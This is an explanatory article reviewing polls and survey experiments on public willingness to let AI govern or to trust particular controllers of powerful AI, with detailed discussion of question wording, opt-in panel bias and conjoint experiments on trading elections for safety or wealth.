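# Public tolerance for centralized rule by trusted AI or its controllers

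## What kinds of centralized rule are people asked about?

For several years, pollsters and academic researchers have asked the public whether they would let an artificial intelligence govern, and whom they would trust to control the most powerful AI systems. Both questions concern centralized rule, in which one person, body or system makes binding decisions with few outside checks. The answers can look contradictory. In one round of Global Dialogues, an international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them as their preferred way for their community to make decisions. The participants were 1,103 mostly young internet users in 69 countries, so neither figure describes the world's population. However, both figures come from the same pool of people,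 so its make-up can't explain the gap.

Part of the explanation is that people can believe an AI could decide better without wanting to give up their own say. Polls also tend not to distinguish rule by AI, where an AI system itself makes binding public decisions, from rule by a controller, meaning the company, government, leader or joint body that directs a powerful AI system. A president who governs with the help of a very capable AI is still a human ruler, with human reasons for wanting to stay in office.

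### Four arrangements

Survey questions on this subject describe at least four arrangements, which differ in who could object to a decision and who could end the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can object | Who can take the power back |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that makes law | The AI system, on most or all public policy | Citizens, if courts or legislators outside the AI's authority survive | Nobody, unless the law that handed over the power keeps a way to repeal it and people can enforce the repeal |
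| An AI that holds one office or a share of the votes | The AI within its office, or the AI together with the human members of an assembly | Human colleagues, courts, voters | The legislature or the voters, by abolishing the post |
| A leader, company or government that controls a powerful AI | The people who give the AI its instructions | Courts, opposition and press against a government; regulators, shareholders and customers against a company | Voters, or the state in a company's case, as long as the controller can't use the AI to stop them |
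| A national or international body with sole authority over advanced AI | The body's officials, and the member states if it is international | Firms that want a licence, and member governments; most citizens only through their own government | A national parliament, or enough member states acting together |

The questions seldom include the information in the last two columns. Rasmussen Reports, in *Toplines* (2025), asked 1,496 likely American voters under 40 about the first arrangement. One question proposed taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system authority "to control the majority of public policy decisions". Another proposed letting the AI determine individuals' rights, including rights of speech, religion and property, and a third proposed giving it command of the world's largest militaries. None of the three mentions a court of appeal, a fixed term or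 a way to end the AI's rule. These omissions matter more for the second and third proposals, because an AI that determines speech rights could limit criticism of its own decisions, and one that commands the militaries would be hard to remove.

Giving an AI a few seats in a parliament is a much smaller step. *European Tech Insights 2021* (Center for the Governance of Change, 2021) asked respondents how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to the respondents' data, to "maximise your interests". The question leaves the number of seats open. If the algorithm got ten out of four hundred, the human members could easily outvote it. Yet the publication's opening summary describes respondents as supporting "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms", which most readers will take to mean replacing all of them.

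For controllers the fullest list comes from three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, set out six possibilities and described who would run the most capable systems under each:

- Under the US government, only licensed operators would run them, such as government laboratories, contractors and some universities.
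- Under a foreign government, only organizations which that government had registered and audited would.
- Under a multinational organization, a small set of approved operators would, subject to shared safety criteria.
- Under a public-private partnership, consortia of companies, universities and public laboratories would run them jointly.
- Under private industry, firms would carry on as now, with their own internal review boards.
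- With no oversight, anyone with enough computing power, skilled staff and a copy of the model could.

Sargent and colleagues then gave respondents short labels for these options and asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" They read the answers as views about who should *oversee* advanced AI. They chose the wording because they thought people find it easier to say who should run a system than to compare governance structures, which is probably true. But someone who wants private firms to operate AI under a strict government inspector has no obvious answer to choose. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, instead asked Americans who should *determine* the development of such systems. Operating a system, inspecting it and deciding whether anyone may build it are separate powers, and a person could sensibly give them to three different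 bodies.

The fourth arrangement, international control, has the same problem. Proposals include an inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would keep a register of approved operators and visit their sites, and a "CERN for AI", a laboratory jointly funded by its member states that could run advanced systems itself. A respondent who ticks "a multinational partnership" may have either in mind. Ticking it also doesn't mean agreeing that everyone else should stop running such systems.

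### Legitimate in whose eyes, and on what grounds?

Researchers often defend such surveys by saying that governance needs legitimacy. The word covers two questions posed in *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy: why do people put up with others' power over them, and should they?

An authority has descriptive legitimacy when people believe it has the right to rule. The sociologist Max Weber traced such beliefs to tradition, faith in a particular leader or trust in the law, and thought they produced steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit. An authority has normative legitimacy when it actually has the right to rule, whatever people believe. *Political Legitimacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) explains that philosophers want both terms because a government can claim the right to rule, and be obeyed enough to govern effectively, without having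 that right.

Suppose a city lets an AI system set its annual budget. If 70% of residents tell a pollster that the system is entitled to do so, the poll measures descriptive legitimacy. Whether the other 30% have a duty to comply with the budget is a normative question, and philosophers disagree about how much other people's acceptance affects whether they do.

The political theorist David Beetham thought that even the descriptive question can't be answered just by counting believers. He considered power legitimate when people can justify it by their own beliefs about what makes power rightful. The residents might believe that whoever spends their taxes must answer to them at elections. An AI that sets the budget breaks that rule, even if most of them are content with it when polled. To detect this, researchers would have to ask residents what entitles anyone to set a budget, as well as whether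 they like the idea of the AI doing it.

People can also accept the same ruler for different reasons. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy, taking the first two from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and representation in making the rules. Output legitimacy comes from how well the rules solve people's problems. Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation the governing process is.

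The city's AI would have a claim to input legitimacy if residents elected the council that sets its priorities. Throughput legitimacy would require the AI to publish reasons for each line of the budget, and the city to hold hearings before the figures became final and name an official who answers for mistakes. Output legitimacy depends on whether the buses run and the budget balances. Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, falls mainly under throughput. Reversibility, the ability of a public to take back power it has handed over, is harder to place because it depends both on residents' votes and on whether anyone at city hall still knows how to draw up a budget.

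Schmidt stresses that these grounds affect one another. A secret procedure can turn residents against a budget that serves them well, and no amount of consultation will make them accept one that leaves the water mains to burst. In the European Union, which is Schmidt's own case, results and consultation come largely from the Union's institutions, while voting and representation happen mostly in the member countries. An international authority over AI would probably be divided in the same way, so it could be competent and open while ordinary voters remained several steps away from anyone with the power to change its policies.

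Most poll questions cover only one of these grounds. For example, the question of whether AI "could make better decisions" is about output. A person can answer yes and still think a city is badly governed if its residents have no vote on the budget.

### What each kind of question can show

A plain agree-or-disagree question gives everyone the same statement and measures how many endorse it when they give up nothing by agreeing. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) put three such statements to 1,007 likely American voters, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. The most popular statement was that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. It didn't specify a mechanism or who would hold the switch, so someone who pictures a government regulator and someone who pictures the company's own engineers both count as agreeing, though they want different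 controllers.

Answers to such questions also depend on what comes just before them. Rasmussen Reports introduced the AI lawmaker by saying that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of their officials and politicians, and introduced the AI commander with a reminder of the war in Ukraine. The military question also said the AI would take command specifically to reduce deaths from war, so a "yes" could express trust in an AI to run the army or simply a wish for fewer people to die.

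A forced choice shows which of two options people prefer, so the result depends on both options. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between a ban on local data centres and data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the same ban, worded identically, fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to follow safety and other rules. The survey therefore doesn't give a single figure for how many Americans want to ban data centres. A poll that offers only an AI government or the present politicians has the same weakness, because some of those who choose the AI might have preferred better politicians.

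The data-centre comparison can't show which part of the regulated option influenced people, because that option combined safety requirements, security standards, transparency, protection against extreme risks and help for displaced workers. Perhaps people were responding mainly to the retraining.

A vignette experiment deals with this problem by changing one thing at a time. Participants are randomly assigned to read different versions of a short scenario, then answer the same question. For example, half might read that an AI sets the city budget and the council can overrule it, while the other half read that the council cannot. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups' answers comes from the council's veto, apart from random error. If 55% approve with the veto and 40% without it, the veto raises approval by 15 percentage points in that scenario. A conjoint experiment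 extends this method by varying many features at once.

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them representative of the country. For that, researchers need a probability sample, in which they select people at random from the population and know each person's chance of being chosen. Many AI polls instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay. Splitting a sample also makes the results less precise. With 1,000 randomly chosen people and opinion evenly divided, the usual 95% margin of error on a single percentage is 1.96 × √(0.25/1000), or about 3 points. For the difference between two groups of 500, it is about 6 points, so researchers could easily miss a modest effect of the veto.

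Survey experiments are a minority of the evidence on public attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments.

### Asking about a system nobody has lived under

People can draw on years of paying tax when a pollster asks about a tax rise, but nobody has lived in a country where an AI makes the law. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory from political science that people answer survey questions by averaging whatever considerations are on their minds at that moment. When asked about an AI legislator, they might think of a helpful chatbot, a film about AI and a recent scandal in parliament. If so, some of the apparent enthusiasm for AI government reflects dissatisfaction with politicians.

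People also answer questions about things they know nothing about. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 12% of respondents said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about a political candidate the pollsters had made up. Offering a "don't know" option helps, but Dreksler and colleagues report that only 11% of the questions in a large database of AI surveys had one. The question about parliamentary seats for an algorithm shows only four answers, two in favour and two against.

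Some of this support may also be noise. Around 4% of respondents will say yes to nearly anything, including the claim that lizard people control the world. That is close to the 3.7% who chose to have an AI decide for them, so the number who really want this could be even smaller. The Pew Research Center also found that 4% to 7% of respondents from online opt-in sources give bogus answers that lean systematically towards the positive, which can inflate support. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a figure like 36.6%. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports the same comparison favouring AI over government representatives across three rounds of Global Dialogues between March and August 2025, which makes a fluke unlikely but doesn't show what people had in mind when they agreed.

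Biały and colleagues criticize studies for using "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although a person may find AI impressive, dislike it and still use it daily. They also found that artificial general intelligence, the kind of system that could plausibly run a government, was almost absent from the empirical studies. Much of the older evidence is about narrower tools, so applying it to an AI ruler involves guesswork.

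Familiarity with those tools may not make the guess much better. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults, in which 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. Daily users correctly judged 49% of a set of factual statements about AI, compared with 48% for the whole sample. Since late 2024, confidence in AI to act in the public interest had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure barely moved. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. Rutgers calls the reversal surprising and gives no cause for it, but one plausible reading is that many people asked about AI answer partly about whoever they think controls it.

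## How many people say they would let AI govern?

Since at least 2019, pollsters have asked people whether they would hand some or all of a government's work to an AI. In Europe and the United States, between a quarter and a half have usually said yes. In the autumn of 2026, about eight in ten Americans said in one poll that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for their government. Both results can be right because the questions are so different, but the human-control poll used a better sample than the polls on AI government.

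### The European polls

In January 2019 the Center for the Governance of Change, at IE University in Spain, polled 2,500 European adults. A quarter of them preferred AI to politicians for important decisions about running their country. According to TechCentral, the share was one in three in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) counts eight countries, while the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* lists seven. The Forum's article also describes the AI in one place as making policy decisions and in another as guiding them, which would leave ministers free to ignore the AI.

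Two years later the center asked about giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. NBC Washington reported that 2,769 people in 11 countries responded and that 51% of the Europeans were in favour. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* (2021) gives the national results. Support was 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy and 56% in Estonia, but 54% of Germans, 56% of the Dutch and 69% of the British were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60% of Americans opposed it.

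If the center split its sample about evenly, it had about 250 people in each country, and the margin of error on each national figure is about 6 points even with random selection. The German result is then too close to show which side had the majority. The gap between Spain and Britain is much too large to be chance, since 69% against in Britain leaves at most 31% in favour. The Chinese figure is hard to compare with either because Chinese voters don't directly elect their national legislature, so a respondent there who gives some of its seats to an algorithm gives up less than a Spaniard would.

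IE University announced these findings by saying that one in two Europeans want to replace their MPs with robots. This overstates the proposal in the same way as the opening summary of the center's publication.

In a later round, in 2024, 34% of Europeans aged 18 to 34 said they would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf, according to India Education Diary's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections*, which reprints the university's press release. Unlike the earlier questions, this one was about delegating a single vote, and elected politicians would still govern. Respondents of all ages mostly supported AI for jobs like managing traffic and opposed it for parole decisions.

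### Young American voters

The most drastic proposals come from the poll of likely American voters under 40, whose wording the previous section described. Rasmussen Reports, a polling company, carried it out between 31 October and 2 November 2025 with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that sponsored it. Rasmussen Reports gives these results for the 1,496 respondents:

| Proposal | Support | Of which strongly | Oppose | Of which strongly | Not sure |
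|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI controls the majority of public policy decisions | 41% | 20% | 49% | 34% | 10% |
| AI determines the rights of individuals and families | 36% | 15% | 56% | 38% | 9% |
| AI controls all of the world's largest militaries | 35% | 15% | 56% | 40% | 9% |

Each proposal had more opponents than supporters, and far more strong opponents than strong supporters. Still, a remarkable 41% supported taking power away from most human lawmakers.

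The wording of the three questions encouraged people to say yes. All three include the condition "If AI continues to improve" and describe the system as advanced, which encourages people to imagine something better than the AI they know. The question about policy begins with unhappiness about politicians, and the question about rights begins with many Americans' dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. Neither question explicitly states that the AI would do better, but respondents can easily infer it because the AI is introduced right after the complaint. Only the military question includes a definite benefit, fewer deaths in war, and none of the three includes a reason to say no.

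Some coverage described the proposals differently from the survey questions. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) reports that more than a third of young voters would let AI "replace" the Constitution and the Supreme Court, but the question proposed revising the Constitution and did not specify what would happen to the Court. The Washington Times (2025) described an AI "capable of running the government more efficiently", but the question did not include that claim.

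The poll's sponsor was warning about AI government, not promoting it. Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland center behind the poll, called the results "stunning" and saw in them an "AI strong man mentality" among the young. But an organization that wants to warn people about a trend has a reason to prefer a high number, and one-sided introductions to questions tend to produce one. The questions, which Rasmussen Reports published in full, are therefore worth reading closely, but this isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the answers.

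### One question, asked again and again

In several rounds of Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project has asked whether AI could make better decisions on the participant's behalf than their government representatives. The results are the closest thing to a time series. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that nearly 38% of about 1,050 participants agreed in Round 4, in May 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives 38% for Round 6, in August. In Round 9, the figure was 36.6%, as mentioned at the start of the previous section.

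The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025), a review of the organization's year, claims a much higher number, with 58% of participants agreeing that AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives.

This is almost certainly a mix-up between two questions. In Round 4, 58% of participants said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% said the same of elected officials. The 38% from that round comes from a different question, about decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers the same year, reports the two questions separately and gives 37% for better decisions, as does Agnew, the organization's research director. *Democracy and AI* is also imprecise about the number of participants. It claims over 10,000 in six dialogues, while *How the World Lives with AI* reports just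 over 6,000 in seven rounds, and about 1,000 people took part in each round.

So about 37% is the figure to use. *How the World Lives with AI* also makes a smaller error when it states that 58% of people trust chatbots *more than* elected representatives. The data show that 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust elected representatives, but not how many trust chatbots more. The share who trust chatbots but not representatives could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts representatives also trusts chatbots, to 58%, if nobody trusts both. This range doesn't account for people who trust both or neither, but to different degrees.

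The Collective Intelligence Project's own headlines can also overstate agreement. In its summary of the 2025 rounds, the organization says "the global public" consistently reports that AI could make better decisions than their representatives, but in every round with a published figure, most participants did not agree. The participants also don't represent the global public. The organization recruits them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and reports that 67% of those in Round 9 were under 35.

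*Democracy and AI* also reports that 28% would want an AI to overrule existing laws or officials whenever it calculated that doing so would bring a better result. This goes further than thinking that an AI could decide well, so it makes sense that fewer people would accept it. Given the trouble with the 58%, it would be wise to check this number against the organization's published raw data before relying on it.

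### Eight in ten for human control

The strongest recent evidence on the other side is a poll by the AP-NORC Center. About eight in ten American adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The center, run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed a probability sample of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

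The respondents considered some goals more important than others. As many of them wanted the government to protect workers, but only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. It is easy to call a goal important when a pollster doesn't mention its drawbacks, but if the respondents had been calling everything important, those figures would be much closer together.

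This result for all Americans is arithmetically compatible with 41% of the younger ones wanting an AI to control most policy. Adults under 40 are somewhat more than a third of the adult population, so 41% of them would be about 15% of all adults, less than the roughly 20% of the AP-NORC sample who did not rate human control as very important. But most of the people who care less about human control would then have to be under 40, and the poll gives little sign of that. On a related question, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60 that AI is developing too fast.

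It seems more likely that many people would say yes to both pollsters. "Human control" could mean that humans make every decision, or only that they can switch the system off. Someone could consistently want an AI to draft the tax code and a president to be able to veto it. The Heartland question is also about taking power from "most" human lawmakers, so a respondent can imagine the rest overseeing the AI.

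The AP-NORC respondents were also reluctant to take an AI's advice on voting, with 10% saying they had used AI or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for in the approaching midterm elections. This gives some idea of how many people rely on AI for a much smaller political decision than those a government makes. It isn't comparable with the 34% of young Europeans who would trust an app to vote for them, because the ages, countries and questions differ.

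### Could false answers explain the Heartland figures?

The Heartland poll found the most support for AI control of policy among young and Hispanic respondents, but these results are questionable because the Pew Research Center has found that false answers in opt-in polls are most common in those groups. In the detailed results from Rasmussen Reports, 59% of Hispanic respondents supported AI control, compared with 33% of white respondents. Combining the published age groups gives about 50% support among people under 30 and 32% among those aged 30 to 39.

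Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes how large the problem can be. In February 2022, Pew asked people in an opt-in survey whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of those who identified as Hispanic and 2% of everyone else. The true share of Americans who hold one rounds to zero. Another study compared three opt-in samples with three probability-based panels. Young and Hispanic opt-in respondents were significantly more likely than others to answer yes to at least ten of 16 unrelated questions, while hardly anyone of any age in the probability panels did so. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates among demographic subgroups* (2023) also reports especially large errors for these two groups on many of the same variables.

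Pew's researchers suspect, but aren't certain, that some people who click through surveys for the reward claim to be young or Hispanic so that the screening questions don't turn them away. Whatever the reason, the false answers are counted in those groups' results and don't mean that young or Hispanic people are less honest.

Opt-in polls can produce very different results from probability surveys. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the identical question to a probability panel the following month, and 3% agreed. The opt-in poll also found that 48% of under-30s opposed legal abortion, compared with 23% in Pew's survey. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* identifies the December poll as one by YouGov and *The Economist*, both well-known organizations. Pew acknowledges that opt-in polls can do about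 as well as traditional ones at some tasks, such as election polling.

How much of the 41% could such answers account for? Suppose that a share *b* of a group says yes to anything, and that the others answer sincerely. Then

reported support = *b* + (1 − *b*) × sincere support,

and therefore

sincere support = (reported support − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

Pew's figures suggest some possible values of *b*. The submarine question gives 12% for young respondents, 24% for Hispanic respondents and 2% for others. The abortion question suggests a much higher value, since raising 23% to 48% would have required about 32% of the under-30s in that poll to be false respondents who all gave the anti-abortion answer.

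| Group in the Heartland poll | Reported support for AI control of policy | Assumed automatic yeses | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 33% | 2% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 59% | 24% | 46% |
| Under 30 | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| Under 30, worst case | 50% | 32% | 26% |

In the middle two rows, support falls but stays high, and the gap between Hispanic and white respondents shrinks from 26 points to 14. In the worst case, support among people under 30 falls below the 32% reported for those in their thirties, so the enthusiasm of the youngest voters, which Rasmussen Reports presented as a finding, might not exist. Even then, overall support among likely voters under 40 would be about 29%. The overall figure would fall to 10% only if about a third of the whole sample answered yes automatically.

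These bounds are rough. Rasmussen Reports describes the poll as a telephone and online survey, but its announcement doesn't explain how it recruited the online respondents, and Pew's findings apply only to whatever part of the sample came from an opt-in source. The formula also assumes that false respondents always say yes. If they instead click at random among the five answers, two of which are supportive, they will choose a supportive one 40% of the time, which is almost exactly the share the poll found. Random clicking would therefore barely change the overall figure, but it would pull every group towards 40% and make the difference between Hispanic and white respondents look smaller than it is.

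The detailed results contain a hint of yes-saying. The poll asked three yes-or-no background questions, and each time the people who answered yes were more likely to support AI control of policy. Among those who had met someone through a dating app in the past year, 59% supported it, compared with 33% of those who hadn't. For current students the figures were 57% and 35%, and for people with children at home 44% and 37%. Students and people who use dating apps tend to be younger, which could explain the first two gaps. Age doesn't explain the third, since parents are probably older on average than other people under 40. Young parents may have some other reason to like the idea, but a few hundred careless yes answers would also produce this pattern.

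### Sincere people also lean towards yes

Honest answers can still overstate support. According to Pew, agree-or-disagree questions draw positive answers from people who have no opinion or find the question confusing, and most people find the idea of an AI lawmaker confusing. This affects the Global Dialogues question most directly, because respondents had to agree or disagree with a statement. The Heartland questions offer "oppose" and "not sure" as well as "support", which helps, but they describe only the case for change. The same tendency could also inflate the eight in ten for human control, so it can't explain why one figure is twice the other.

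The order of the questions may matter too. The Heartland poll first asked people to rate President Trump and recall their 2024 vote, then told them that many Americans are unhappy with their politicians, and then asked about the AI. Someone who has just been thinking about a president they dislike might find a machine more attractive than they would after a question about their phone crashing. People who have accepted an AI lawmaker may also feel a little inconsistent if they refuse an AI that defines rights. This might help explain why support fell by only 6 points between control of policy and command of the world's largest militaries.

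To measure these effects, a pollster would have to ask the questions in a different order to each of two randomly chosen halves of the sample, and the published results include no such comparison. Another poll by the same firm gives a rough check on whether this age group says yes to big changes in general. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines 2* (2025) covers 1,201 likely voters aged 18 to 39, surveyed in August 2025, and at least 44% supported some legal cap on personal income. That result is consistent with either a generation with radical politics or a sample that agrees to most things.

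Panel quality can't fully explain the high figures, however, because non-probability surveys can also produce very low ones. Rutgers ran one in the summer of 2026, and fewer than one in ten of its 5,154 respondents would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Respondents could instead choose a limited role for AI, and many did. When people can only support or oppose an AI with full authority, some who want something in between will choose support.

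### Why the polls don't add up to a trend

Put in order of date, the headline figures look as though they ought to tell a story about growing acceptance.

| Poll | Who answered | What they accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | Adults in seven or eight European countries | AI in place of politicians for important decisions | 25% |
| The Next Web on IE University's poll, 2021 | Europeans | An algorithm in some parliamentary seats | 51% |
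| India Education Diary on IE University's poll, 2024 | Europeans aged 18 to 34 | An AI app that votes for them | 34% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, August 2025 | Paid online participants in many countries | AI could decide better than representatives | 38% |
| Rasmussen Reports, autumn 2025 | Likely US voters under 40 | AI control of most public policy | 41% |
| Labow, September 2026 | US adults, probability sample | Human control of AI as a high government priority | about 80% |

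The question differs in every row, and the population in nearly every row, so the figures can't be read as a trend in which European support for AI government doubled in two years, collapsed, partly recovered in America and then gave way to a backlash. Even the 2019 and 2021 polls, which the same university ran, are hard to compare. In Britain, about one in three people preferred AI to politicians in 2019, and at most 31% would have given seats to an algorithm in 2021. Dutch and German support may have risen from one in three to as much as 44% and 46%, but the 2021 proposal was much less drastic. Some opinions may really have changed, perhaps during the pandemic, but we can't tell from these two polls how much of the difference was due to that rather than to the milder proposal and the different set of countries.

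The American figures from 2021 and 2025 are similar by coincidence and don't show that opinion stayed the same. In 2021, 60% of Americans opposed algorithmic parliamentarians, so at most 40% can have accepted them. In 2025, 41% of likely voters under 40 accepted putting an AI in charge of most policy. The second proposal is far more extreme, and the second group is younger.

Only the Global Dialogues rounds repeat one question with a similar kind of sample each time. The Collective Intelligence Project noticed slightly more agreement in each of the three 2025 rounds it compared, but agreement in Round 9 was then about a point lower than in Round 6. Two random samples of 1,000 people can easily differ by 4 points even when nobody has changed their mind, so the small rise and fall could both be due to chance.

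## Will people give up elections for safety, wealth or competence?

People can tell a pollster that an AI should run the country without giving anything up. Political scientists have asked tens of thousands of people a harder question: would they rather live in a country with free elections or in one that is safer or richer? Most choose elections when the other country is only richer. Many would give up elections to escape a very dangerous country, and they would give up courts, parliaments and free speech for much smaller gains. The countries in these experiments don't have AI rulers, so the results bear only indirectly on AI government, but they measure how much people would want in return for giving up democratic control, which the polls on AI don't.

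### How a conjoint experiment works

The researchers use conjoint experiments. A respondent might see the following table and have to pick one of the two invented countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| How leaders come to power | Free and fair elections | A military coup |
| Crime and public safety | Very dangerous | Very safe |
| Your own wealth | About average | About average |

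A computer fills in every entry at random, separately for each country, so in the next pair both countries might hold elections, or one might be better in every way.

Suppose 1,000 people each see three pairs of countries, and each feature has two versions. Together they judge 6,000 countries, about 3,000 with free elections and 3,000 without. If they pick 1,800 of the countries with elections and 1,200 of those without, the shares are 60% and 40%. The difference of 20 percentage points is the average effect of free elections, known as the average marginal component effect. The researchers don't need to correct for safety or wealth, because the computer made countries with and without elections equally safe and rich on average.

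The 60% figure isn't the share of people who prefer elections, because in half of the pairs both countries have elections or neither does, and those choices can't reveal anything about elections. The other 1,500 pairs are direct contests between a country with elections and one without, and the country with elections wins 1,050 of them, or 70%. As a rule of thumb, an effect of 20 points means winning about 70 of every 100 direct contests, and an effect of 5 points means winning about 55.

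To measure a trade-off, researchers compare countries that are good on one feature and bad on the other, like those in the table. Suppose that safety has an effect of 25 points and that the effects of safety and elections add up. Respondents would then pick 47.5% of the dangerous countries with elections and 52.5% of the safe countries without them. The safe country is 5 points ahead, so respondents should choose it in about 55 of every 100 pairs that contain both kinds of country. Researchers could count only those pairs, but they make up an eighth of all pairs in this example, so comparing how often each kind is picked across all pairs uses many more of the answers.

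Careless respondents distort these results less than they distort the polls on AI government. Someone who clicks at random picks countries with and without elections equally often, which pulls every effect towards zero but can't produce a preference that nobody has. If a fifth of the sample did this, a true effect of 25 points would come out as 20.

### A very safe country without elections

*Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* (Chu, Williamson and Yeung, 2025) reports the experiment with the widest range of features. Its abstract lists the six countries as Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States, but its introduction lists South Korea instead of Thailand. Thailand is correct, since the paper reports a Thai sample and no South Korean one. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025), where Chu works, also lists Thailand in its account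 of a related survey by the same three researchers.

The respondents were 1,008 people in Egypt, 1,022 in India, 1,047 in Italy, 1,012 in Japan, 1,037 in Thailand and 1,024 in the United States. All came from opt-in panels, with quotas for age, gender and education, and had to pass an attention check. For each of three pairs of countries, they said where they would prefer "to be born and grow up".

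Three of the ten features described democracy:

- how leaders come to power, with free and fair elections as one option and unfair elections, unelected elites, hereditary succession and military coups as the others
- whether people can express themselves and organize without government repression
- whether the leader must respect the authority of the legislature and the courts

The other seven were the country's income, its safety, political corruption, access to good health care, the treatment of minorities, the respondent's own wealth and whether the respondent would belong to the majority group. Putting so many features side by side also lets someone who would rather be rich than able to vote pick the richer country without admitting why.

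Elections and safety mattered most. Respondents were 14 to 21 points less likely to pick a country that chose its leaders by any method other than free and fair elections. They were 21 points less likely to pick a very dangerous country than a very safe one. Severe repression of speech and organizing reduced a country's chance of being picked by about 12 points, the same as making the respondent poor instead of rich. A leader who could bypass the legislature and courts reduced it by only 7. Corruption, health care and the remaining features each had an effect below 14 points.

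Chu and colleagues then compared very dangerous countries that had a democratic feature with very safe countries that lacked it. They also compared countries that had the feature but left the respondent poorer than most with countries that lacked it but made the respondent wealthier than most. A positive number in the table means respondents leaned towards the country without the democratic feature.

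| What the safer or richer country lacks | Very safe instead of very dangerous | Wealthier than most instead of poorer than most |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections | +5 points | −4 points |
| Freedom to speak and organize | +9 points | −1 point (no clear difference) |
| Checks by the legislature and courts | +15 points | +4 points |

By the rule of thumb above, the 5 points in the first row mean that the very safe country without elections would win about 55 of 100 direct contests. That is a narrow majority for a choice between extremes of safety. A very safe country without checks on its leader would win about 65.

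The results in the table are close to what simple subtraction gives. Safety is worth 21 points and checks on the leader 7, so the safe country should lead by 14, and the measured lead was 15. People don't seem to treat any of the three democratic features as non-negotiable. They weigh each one against a country's other features, and elections count heavily. The same subtraction suggests that respondents would accept corrupt politicians to keep elections, since corruption had a smaller effect. Chu and colleagues directly tested elections against health care and the national economy, and people kept elections in both cases.

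Only extreme danger made respondents give up elections. They preferred a "somewhat dangerous" country with elections to any country without them, even a very safe one. When the country with elections was very dangerous, they were indifferent between it and a "somewhat safe" country without elections. The distinction between the two levels of danger is a little unclear because an error in the Japanese survey showed both labels at once to people who should have seen only one.

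Respondents who had said before the experiment that democracy was very important to them were less willing than others to give it up for personal wealth, but about as willing to give it up for safety. Strong support for democracy in a poll may therefore be a poor guide to what people would accept when they are frightened.

### Does it depend on the word "dangerous"?

Chu and colleagues contrast this result with an experiment by Anja Neundorf and colleagues, who described invented countries by their crime rates. Among participants in 32 real countries, high crime made no significant difference to which invented country they picked. Elections had an effect of 16 points and economic prosperity had an effect of 15. People again cared least about constraints on the leader.

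Chu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. First, a "crime rate" is abstract, whereas anyone can imagine living somewhere "very dangerous". Second, Neundorf and colleagues offered only two levels of crime, and neither may have been bad enough for respondents to give up elections. Chu and colleagues offered four levels of safety, and people gave up elections only at the worst one. But the number of levels can't explain why crime had no effect at all, because in the six-country experiment safety would still have had the second-largest effect without the "very dangerous" level. The wording probably accounts for much of the difference, so a politician who talks about danger may persuade more people than one who quotes statistics.

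### The price of elections in money

A conjoint experiment can also express the value of elections as an amount of income. Researchers divide the effect of elections by the effect of income:

price of elections = effect of free elections / effect of one extra average income.

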